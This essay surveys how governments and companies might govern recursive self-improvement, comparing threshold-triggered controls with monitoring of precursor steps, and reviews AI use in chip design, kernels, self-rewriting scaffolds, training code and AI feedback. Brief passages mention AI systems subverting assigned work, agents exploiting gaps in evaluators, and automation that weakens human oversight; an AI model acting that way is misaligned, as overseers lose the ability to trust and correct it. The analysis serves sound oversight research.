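# Governing recursive self-improvement: controls triggered by a threshold, or monitoring of the steps that lead to it

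## What recursive self-improvement is and the two ways of governing it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then build even better ones, with each generation speeding up the work on the next. The idea was theoretical for decades, but in 2026 several of the largest AI companies said they were getting close to it, and some published figures on how much of their research their models now do.

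Governments and companies can try to keep recursive self-improvement under human control in two broad ways. They can set a danger threshold in advance and require safeguards, or a halt, once an AI system reaches it. Or they can monitor the ordinary commercial steps that lead towards the threshold, such as using AI to write training code, and decide along the way whether to intervene.

### From Good's machine to a company's research process

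The statistician I. J. Good described the classic version of recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a still better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

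The argument leaves the speed of improvement open. A machine might need ten years of experiments to design a better successor. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, distinguishes two patterns of growth that people often confuse. In exponential growth the rate is constant, so each doubling takes the same time, while in hyperbolic growth the rate rises as the quantity grows. In the simplest hyperbolic case, if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so infinitely many doublings fit within two years, which is the mathematical "singularity". Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow any real system long before that point, so that growth follows an S-curve. They also say that nobody knows where those frictions begin for automated AI research.

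Good's account differs from present practice in another way, which matters more for governance. His process starts with a machine that already surpasses people at everything. The present process started with systems that were much worse than people at most research, and people did whatever the systems could not, so no single machine's arrival marks its beginning.

At AI companies, recursive self-improvement involves a whole organisation rather than one program rewriting itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a loop that runs through AI agents, people, evaluators and infrastructure together. A large organisation produces an improved model, then uses it as a tool in further development. Theorists have also studied the single-program version. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" was a design for a program that would change its own code once it could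 prove the change was an improvement.

### What counts

Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, define recursive self-improvement differently. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published the same month, uses the term to mean that "AI development is itself accelerated by AI", and reports early signs of this in existing systems. The two companies could therefore agree on every fact about each other's models and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

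OpenAI now uses the word "full" to distinguish the stronger form of recursive self-improvement (RSI). In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, it says it does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI".

Views outside the companies are similar. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press explainer in the Los Angeles Times, cites the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun, who said that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. By his account, a kind of recursion is not new. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, emphasized that the work goes faster as AI does more of it.

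Recursive self-improvement is hardest to define when people still play some part in it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes a working group in October 2026 whose job was to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The group soon found that it had to settle what the term covered. One question was whether it includes cases where people carry out some of the steps and AI speeds up the rest, which Conitzer thinks is already happening. Another was whether it includes cases where AI does all the work but people have to supply more hardware or approve each proposal. A human is then formally in charge, but may go on approving steps that he or she no longer understands because the AI argues that they are safe. The group did fill a spreadsheet with conditions, which ranged from fixing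 security holes in ordinary software to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with human interests. Conitzer suspects that the conditions varied so widely because the members were imagining different futures.

Researchers have used "self-improvement" for a chatbot that revises its own draft, a model that trains on text it wrote, an agent that edits its own code, and systems that conduct research unaided. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats self-improvement as a matter of degree, sorting these cases by what gets improved and by how much of the improvement loop runs without a person.

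When a rule on recursive self-improvement takes effect depends largely on how it defines the term. A law that took effect "when recursive self-improvement begins" would have been in force by June 2026 under OpenAI's wording, but under Anthropic's it would wait until AI could do the whole job alone. It is sensible to keep the word "full" to mark this difference. AI systems that build successive, better AI systems are improving recursively, and the process is *full* when no human directs it. A *precursor step* is a use of AI that improves some input to AI development while people still direct the whole process.

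### How a frontier model is made, and where AI can enter

Precursor steps can occur during the production of AI models, which begins with chips. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, uses thousands of specialised processors for training. Engineers write low-level programs called kernels that control how each processor does arithmetic. AI can help lay out the chips' circuits and can rewrite the kernels to run faster.

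Next, the developer filters and cleans the data, which consists of huge collections of text, code and images. An existing model can do the filtering and also generate new training material for its successor. Genewein and colleagues think this kind of feedback is plausibly happening already.

In pretraining, the longest and usually the most expensive stage, the new model learns to predict the next fragment of text across all that data. After each wrong guess, the training code slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. AI helps engineers write this code, run small trials to choose settings, and find faults when a run crashes.

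In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Another model can write the tasks and do the grading. During evaluation, staff test what the new model can do and whether it behaves safely. A model can also draft these tests and read through the results.

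The developer builds a scaffold around the finished model, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a way to divide up long jobs. An AI agent can rewrite the scaffold without changing the model's weights, so one round of this loop can take hours, while a new pretraining run takes months. The developer then uses the model to help its own staff, often before releasing it to the public. This is called internal deployment, and it makes the output of one generation of models an input to the next.

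Improvements of this kind are recursive only when AI improves the research process itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes this from cases such as an agent finding a faster kernel. The faster kernel makes training cheaper, but the next discovery still takes as much research effort as before.

OpenAI uses a classification from the research group Epoch AI that divides that process into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the idea, building the code and data, running the experiment, analysing the results, and communicating them. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's use of coding agents grew in every category, though high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Anthropic likewise reports that its models lag people most in choosing goals.

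Uneven automation of this sort limits how much a gain in one area speeds up overall progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware 2.5 times and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. Multiplied together, these give yearly growth of roughly 11 times in "effective compute", which they round down to 10. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and changed nothing else, the efficiency of algorithms would grow 9 times a year and effective compute about 34 times. Effective compute would then double about 45 percent faster than before, because hardware and spending would still grow at their old rates. OpenAI similarly says that as agents take over some tasks, its researchers spend more of their effort on the tasks agents handle worst, which become the bottleneck.

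### Two chains

A *threshold control* is a rule of the form "if a model can do X, the developer must do Y". The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the example of expertise in weapons of mass destruction. A company or regulator names a "tripwire" capability, and any model that has it must get additional safeguards. Tripwires appeal largely because strong safeguards are expensive, and this way only the models that need them must have them. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind by December 2024, according to a companion piece from the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

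A control triggered by a threshold has four parts: a definition, a test, a determination and a required response. For AI research, the definition might be that a model can carry out a month of research with no human direction. Evaluators turn the definition into a test, with a set of projects and a scoring rule. Somebody with the authority to do so, usually the company itself when the framework is its own, then determines whether the results meet the definition. If they do, the developer must take measures that the rule fixed beforehand, such as tighter security around the weights, limits on internal use or a halt to training. The approach is attractive because nobody has to win the argument for safeguards after the threshold is reached. But the response depends on the earlier steps, and a badly chosen test may never trigger it.

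*Precursor monitoring* means tracking indicators, reporting them, interpreting the reports and possibly responding. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed a set of indicators because they thought capability benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, might miss what was going on inside companies. Their list includes how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than labour, and how often AI systems subvert the work given to them. They want companies and outside organisations to start tracking these indicators now, with government support.

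OpenAI's June blueprint describes how the rest of the monitoring chain could work. Developers would share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models. Independent assessors would check the measurements periodically. CAISI would then help policymakers judge whether further safeguards or policy responses "may be warranted". Unlike controls triggered by a threshold, this process can produce an accurate, alarming and timely report without obliging anyone to act on it.

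*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that Chan and colleagues' metrics come with no clear threshold for too much risk. The criticism is fair, but the metrics can still be useful. Genewein and colleagues regard tracking research automation as a fairly modest measure that could have disproportionately large benefits for forecasting AI progress and perhaps for steering it. A legislature could also close the gap between the two approaches, because any indicator becomes a threshold once a law attaches a number and a mandatory consequence to it. OpenAI has asked Congress for both capability-based regulation and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement.

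*Comprehension Audits* also calls several of the proposed metrics "lagging". Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on what it is used to measure. A restaurant's bookings for next month are a leading indicator of its income because they change first, though they can mislead, since people cancel. Last month's takings are a lagging indicator of income, reliable but available too late to change anything. Bookings are also a lagging indicator of the restaurant's reputation, which rose or fell before anyone booked.

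In AI research, too, whether an indicator gives any warning depends on what it is supposed to warn about. The share of research tasks that AI leads is a lagging indicator of automation, because it records automation that has already happened, but a leading indicator of the next model, which that research will produce. A trend in benchmark scores comes later still, once somebody has tested that model.

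The two approaches differ in when they take effect and in what outsiders can check. A threshold control takes effect only once a model can pass the test, and by then the model may have been in use inside the company for weeks. Monitoring can start today, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the findings. An evaluator with access to a model can rerun a threshold test, whereas most figures on research automation come from developers' own records. OpenAI itself warns that the figures that are easiest to collect, such as the volume of code, have an uncertain relationship to research progress.

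The two approaches also differ in how much proof they require and who must provide it. Under a simple threshold control, development continues until someone shows that a model has reached the threshold. Monitoring can begin with very little proof because it does little harm, but anyone who wants to restrict development based on the results must still argue for it, probably against a company that interprets the same data differently.

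## How AI is already used to build AI

Companies already use AI at nearly every stage of making a model. They say they do this to cut computing costs, shorten training runs and get more work from each engineer. These reasons apply even at companies that aren't pursuing recursive self-improvement, so a regulator who watched only for companies pursuing it would miss most of the steps that lead to it.

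The gains vary widely in size. AI has made one small piece of training code about 52 times faster, and it has cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent. A precursor step's effect on the next model depends on how much of the whole process it changes and how soon the improvement is used in a training run.

### Chip design

Designing a modern chip involves deciding where to place macros, which are large pre-designed blocks such as memory arrays, among many much smaller components. A bad arrangement means longer wires, which make the chip slower and increase its power use. There are far too many possible arrangements to try them all.

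Google researchers announced a machine-learning method for laying out chips in 2020 and published it in *Nature* in 2021. The system, now called AlphaChip, starts from a list of the chip's components and the connections between them. It divides the chip's surface into a grid and places the larger components, called macros, one at a time. Conventional software then positions the smaller components and scores the result on wire length, density and congestion. Training makes the moves that led to good scores more likely, and AlphaChip can train on older chip blocks before it starts on a new one. Engineers then take the layout through the remaining stages of design and checking.

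*That Chip Has Sailed*, by AlphaChip's creators Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of TPU, the company's own AI processor, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. It also says that winning the TPU team's trust took a long time, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the metrics. The team's caution is understandable, since a mistake in a manufactured chip is very expensive to fix.

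Researchers have argued long and bitterly over whether AlphaChip is better than older methods. In a 2022 internal study, Google researchers claimed that simulated annealing did better. Annealing is a decades-old technique in which a program makes random changes to a layout and becomes steadily less likely to keep the bad ones. A Google committee declined to publish the study, saying the data did not support the conclusions. *Nature* began investigating the original AlphaChip paper in 2023, found little that needed correcting, and ended the investigation with an addendum in 2024.

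*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough outside test. Annealing also did better in the group's first attempt. Goldie and colleagues replied that this attempt skipped the practice on older blocks, used a twentieth of the processes that gather training experience, stopped training too early and relied on outdated chip technology. They compared the test to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go.

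Cheng and colleagues have since redone the study to address these objections. They started from the pretrained model that Google released in August 2024, gave it twice the suggested amount of training, and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. Annealing produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven of nine cases and a better overall score in six. AlphaChip did better on one important measure of timing in six of the nine. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the finished-chip measures in five of six cases involving larger designs. For one of those designs, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than 3 for a commercial tool.

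I'd be wrong to treat either side as neutral here.

Kahng helped to create one of the rival methods, and Goldie and colleagues are defending their own work. They point out that Igor Markov, the most prominent critic, held a senior post at Synopsys, which sells competing software. The results from Cheng and colleagues are still the better public evidence, because anyone with the licensed tools can rerun the experiments. They don't show that AlphaChip was useless to Google. AI-made layouts did go into real AI chips, but Google's chip designs are private, so nobody outside the company can say how much the layouts improved the chips.

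More recently, AI has been used in other parts of the chip design process. In October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's models had found ways to shrink chip components that people had already optimised. According to Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips*, human engineers would eventually have found most of these improvements, but the models found them weeks or months sooner.

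The resulting chip, Jalapeño, appeared in June 2026. OpenAI (2026) says that it and its partner Broadcom took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, and that OpenAI's models sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". OpenAI does not say how much time the models saved, and it also credits Broadcom's experience and close work between the hardware and software teams.

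Jalapeño is built for inference, which means running finished models, not training new ones, so its effect on the next model is mostly indirect. Cheaper inference frees processors and money for training and makes it cheaper to run the agents that help with research. OpenAI describes a "flywheel" in which efficient infrastructure leads to better models, better models lead to better products, and revenue from those products pays for more infrastructure. This feedback loop therefore depends on customers as well as engineering.

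The potential savings are large enough to explain the investment. Maginative puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at roughly $50 billion, including about $35 billion for chips at Nvidia's prices. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) also lists more computing capacity and less dependence on Nvidia as motives.

Chipmakers with no interest in building AI models are buying similar tools. In July 2026, the three leading suppliers of chip-design software all moved from AI that helps with single tasks to agents that work unaided for long periods (Burke, 2026, *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*). Synopsys (2026) demonstrated agents for checking chip designs and simulating heat, and claims to reach validated chip code up to 50 times faster. Cadence says customers have used its earlier AI tools in more than 1,000 tape-outs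 (I-Connect007, *Cadence Launches ChipStack AI Super Agent for Next-Gen Chip Design*). These are sales claims and should be treated with some caution, but they show that the tools would have a market even without demand from AI companies.

### Kernels and data-centre scheduling

Software improvements reach working machines much sooner than new chips do. The best-documented examples come from AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025.

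A person gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple program that already solves it, and an evaluator, a program that scores proposed solutions. Language models then suggest changes to the code. Google uses a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ideas. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system compiles and scores each new version, then returns only the best correct programs to a database. The next round builds on those programs.

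Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system of the same name found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The system also found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that takes up much of AI training. This made one important kernel 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Optimising such kernels took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

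The difference between 23 percent and 1 percent follows from simple arithmetic, known in computing as Amdahl's law. If a component takes up a share *p* of the running time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Google's two figures imply that the kernel took up about 5.3 percent of the training time. In a run of 100 days, that is 5.3 days. At 1.23 times the speed the same work takes 4.3 days, so the run finishes in 99 days. The other 94.7 days are exactly as long as they were before.

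By the same formula, even a kernel that took no time at all would leave a run of 94.7 days, less than 6 percent faster than the original. Further progress has to come from other parts of the process, and halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 percent.

Maginative estimates that a large data centre costs $50 billion, which makes 0.7 percent of one site's capacity worth about $350 million. A company would pay for a gain of that size even if it had no interest in recursive self-improvement.

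Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, which in turn speeds up the training of Gemini models, so the system forms a kind of feedback loop. But the speedup helps research only if Google uses the saved time or computing power for something useful, such as a longer training run or more experiments.

Google now regularly uses its AlphaEvolve agent to design the next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve*. In an earlier project, the agent removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that TPU designers checked the change before accepting it. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, calls such work "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The update also says that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's cache, a job that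 had previously taken people months.

Google Cloud offers the agent to other businesses, which gives Google a second reason to keep improving it. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This gain is far larger than Google's 1 percent, probably because Google's engineers had already removed more of the waste in their own systems. Google gives too little detail about Klarna's starting point to be sure.

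People still have to define what counts as success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, and found that they spent many months working out which goals and hidden constraints to write down. An evaluator that leaves something out will reward programs that exploit the omission. AlphaEvolve is therefore limited to problems that a computer can score automatically, such as making a kernel faster, and can't be used to decide which model to build next.

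### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

Scaffolds are easier to change than kernels or chips, and they are where researchers have come closest to a program that improves itself.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine depends on proofs that are practically impossible for a real AI agent to produce. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proofs with a test of whether the agent scores better on programming problems after changing its own code.

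The system started with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. At each step, it picked an agent as a parent, favouring those that scored well and had produced few offspring. The parent went through the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The resulting agent was first tested on 10 programming tasks, and the more promising agents were then tested on larger sets. The system discarded any agent that could no longer edit code and kept the rest in an archive, including mediocre ones, in case they later led to better ones.

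After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, up from 20 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and a routine that tries a problem several times and picks the best attempt.

Those scores are now out of date, as Anthropic says that newer models score close to the maximum on SWE-bench. The comparisons that Zhang and colleagues ran remain useful. When they had the original agent make all the modifications, instead of letting improved agents make them, progress soon tapered off. They also made less progress when they removed the archive and always built on the latest version. The line of agents that produced the best one had twice got worse before it got better, and a system that kept only the current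 best would have discarded those weaker versions.

The new scaffold also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not part of the original run, the starting agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. The score rose less with OpenAI's o3-mini, from 23 to 33 percent. A better scaffold can therefore make a new model more useful as soon as it is released. But the improvement was partly due to how basic the starting agent was. The evolved agent roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agents and fell short of the best commercial ones.

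The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the self-modification work, stayed the same throughout, and the agents could not alter the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version might rewrite its own training code to produce a new model, but they did not attempt this because training a model takes so much computing power. Their system improved how an agent used its model's abilities, but the model still limited what the agent could do.

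Later systems have loosened some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive whole families of agents are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Hyperagents, a system whose procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. That procedure was one of the fixed parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and allowing it to change makes the process harder to supervise because people can no longer rely on it staying the same.

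Several AI companies have a clear commercial reason to do this work, because they sell coding agents and a better scaffold improves the product without a new training run. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and a substantial amount of paid model use, but it produced 80 new agents, or about one every four hours. No other step in the process can complete whole rounds of design, testing and selection that quickly.

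### Training code and experiments

AI's current work on training code is less tidy than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it matters more because it changes the models themselves. OpenAI made the most direct claim that AI does such work when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes the company's account at length.

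According to OpenAI, its research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for GPT-5.3-Codex. Codex tracked patterns during training, analysed the quality of the model's interactions, proposed fixes, and built applications that helped researchers see how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier models. The team also used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later versions, so feedback occurred within the development of a single model.

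The account is plausible, but OpenAI wrote it about its own product at launch. It gives no figure for the time saved and doesn't compare the run with one that people managed alone. People decided what to do with the fixes. The account is good evidence that OpenAI used AI throughout the process, but weak evidence of how much faster the process became.

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also says that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

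Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up research. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a speed-up for engineers. AI might write a large share of the code while only slightly increasing what the company produces. If writing code took up 30 percent of an engineer's week and AI did all of it instantly, the engineer would get through work about 1.4 times as fast, even though AI wrote all the code.

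Anthropic accepts that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and notes that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic runs a controlled test on Claude before each release. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

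The test shows that, within a year, Claude went from being slightly worse than a skilled person working for several hours to being far better at the same narrow job. Anthropic warns against concluding that it can now train its models 52 times faster, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent gain, by contrast, came from production code that experts had already spent years improving.

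Claude also helps when training goes wrong. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a short description of the problem. Claude tested one setting after another until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two or three days. Time saved this way benefits the model in training almost immediately.

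Choosing what to investigate remains harder for AI. Anthropic used 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and had various models propose the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, compared the proposals with the researchers' choices. It rated the proposal better 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

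Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so the comparison overstates the models' ability. On another 127 moments, in which the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Current models can often suggest a better option when a person has chosen poorly, but they rarely improve on a good choice.

People also have to check the work, and Anthropic says that human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to an organisation. The company now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes first. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. Automating the review relieves the bottleneck, but it also removes one of the points at which a person sees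 what goes into the next model.

AI companies have business reasons to use AI in their own development work. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the same coding agents that their staff use, so internal use also tests the product. Researchers are scarce and very expensive, too. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* mentions reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million to attract leading researchers from its rivals.

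### Training data and AI feedback

AI can also produce training data for the next model. A developer might have an existing model write worked solutions to math problems, discard those with wrong answers, and train the new model on the rest. Transformer reports that at the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop" in which one generation helps create data for the next.

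When a new model is trained on an older model's output, much depends on how well that output is filtered. A program can check the answer to an equation or run a piece of code, so the new model can learn from the older one's successes without copying its mistakes. Essays and advice can't be checked this way, so the new model may learn errors that the filter misses. People therefore still choose the sources, design the filters and examine samples, although they can read only a tiny fraction of what a model writes.

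Developers use AI feedback when answers have no simple check. The developer asks a model, instead of a person, which of two answers is better, usually giving it written principles to apply. Training then favours the kind of answer the model prefers. Anthropic's 2022 method, Constitutional AI, established this approach. People write the principles, and the model applies them far more often than human raters could.

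Both methods are attractive because companies need a lot of expert writing and human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect. Developers disclose little about the mix of data used to train their newest models, so this is the hardest of the steps to measure. Google DeepMind lists generating synthetic data among AlphaEvolve's recent uses but doesn't say how much it helped.

The obvious worry about AI feedback is that the grader may be less capable than the model it grades. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined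 working time, using roughly $18,000 of computing power.

That comes to about $22 per hour of an agent's time, which partly explains the commercial interest. The agents designed all the experiments and shared their findings. But they worked many more hours than the two researchers, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This is the most autonomous research among the examples here, but as with AlphaEvolve, people defined success and AI searched for a way to achieve it.

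### Speed and autonomy compared

The times in the table are rough estimates based on the cases above. The speed of feedback includes the wait before an improvement can help with a new model, and this wait is often much longer than the time it takes to find the improvement.

| Precursor step | Speed of feedback | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Usually years: more than a year from design to data centre, then the time needed to train a model | Limited. AI arranges or simplifies components, and engineers set the requirements, check the design and approve manufacture |
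| Kernels and scheduling | Days to find an improvement; weeks or months until it benefits a full training run | High within a problem that people have defined and can score automatically |
| Scaffolds | Hours for a new version and about two weeks for a long series of them | High within the loop. AI chooses and makes the changes, while people usually fix the model, the tests and the selection rule |
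| Training code and experiments | Hours or days, sometimes during the training run itself | High when the goal is clear, lower when someone must decide what to investigate |
| Training data and AI feedback | Weeks or months, when the next model or training stage uses the material | High in writing and grading. People choose the principles, filters and mix of data |

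## How a threshold control works

People still choose the goals and check the results in every precursor step described so far. A threshold control takes effect only when AI comes close to doing the whole job, so it does not restrict those steps.

A threshold rule has to specify what quantity to measure, such as the pace of AI progress, and what level triggers the rule, such as twice the old pace. It also has to specify who judges whether a company's models have reached that level, what standard of evidence the judge uses, and what the company must do once the judge finds that they have.

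A poor choice on any one of these can make the others ineffective. Suppose a company promises to stop training when AI doubles the pace of progress. If a plausible case for a doubling is enough, the company may stop because of a single quarter of unusually fast progress. If the chief executive has to be certain, it may never stop, even though the quantity, level and response are the same in both cases.

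### Why agree to safeguards in advance

Holden Karnofsky explained the reasoning in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper on if-then commitments. A company that waits for proof that a model is dangerous may have no safeguards ready when it gets that proof, but if it pays for every safeguard now, it may fall behind its rivals while protecting against a danger that never arises. A conditional promise postpones most of the expense but still gives the company a reason to prepare. If the safeguards aren't ready in time, the company delays the model.

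People who disagree about when AI will automate research can also agree on the promise. An executive who thinks it won't happen for thirty years can sign and expect to give up almost nothing, while a colleague who expects it within two years gets a firm rule.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, looks back on how this worked in practice. He developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its version. He mainly hoped the promises would push companies to build safeguards faster and give legislators working practices to copy, and he says a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

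Karnofsky has one fairly good example of a promise that worked. Anthropic committed to strong protection against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse) on questions about chemical and biological weapons. Keeping the promise took work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the policy. He is an insider judging his own project, but his account is more credible because he also doubts whether the result was worth all the effort.

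Karnofsky is less satisfied with the idea of a clear line between safe and dangerous models. Anthropic switched on those protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this a "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it.

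The grey zone is probably wider for AI research than for weapons. A trial on weapons can compare novices who have a chatbot with novices who don't, but there is no identical company doing Anthropic's research without AI to serve as a comparison.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. The sign of this is either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

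For a model at High, the framework lists only tighter security as a safeguard. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs the test results and other evidence using "holistic judgment" and makes a recommendation. The company's top leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

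Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version has two for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a comparable cost. Google responds by tightening security around the model's weights and writing a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google's own governance bodies review it before release or large-scale internal use.

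Google also has alert thresholds, which are meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity in March 2025. Google thought a later version might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its threshold for automated research covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, but Anthropic currently tests only AI research. Either of two findings meets the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five.

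The second finding is about the pace of progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall capabilities to improve at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automation, not from extra staff or computing power. Because the wording includes "expect", Anthropic can meet the threshold before any model has shown the doubling. Anthropic said this had happened in a November 2026 filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

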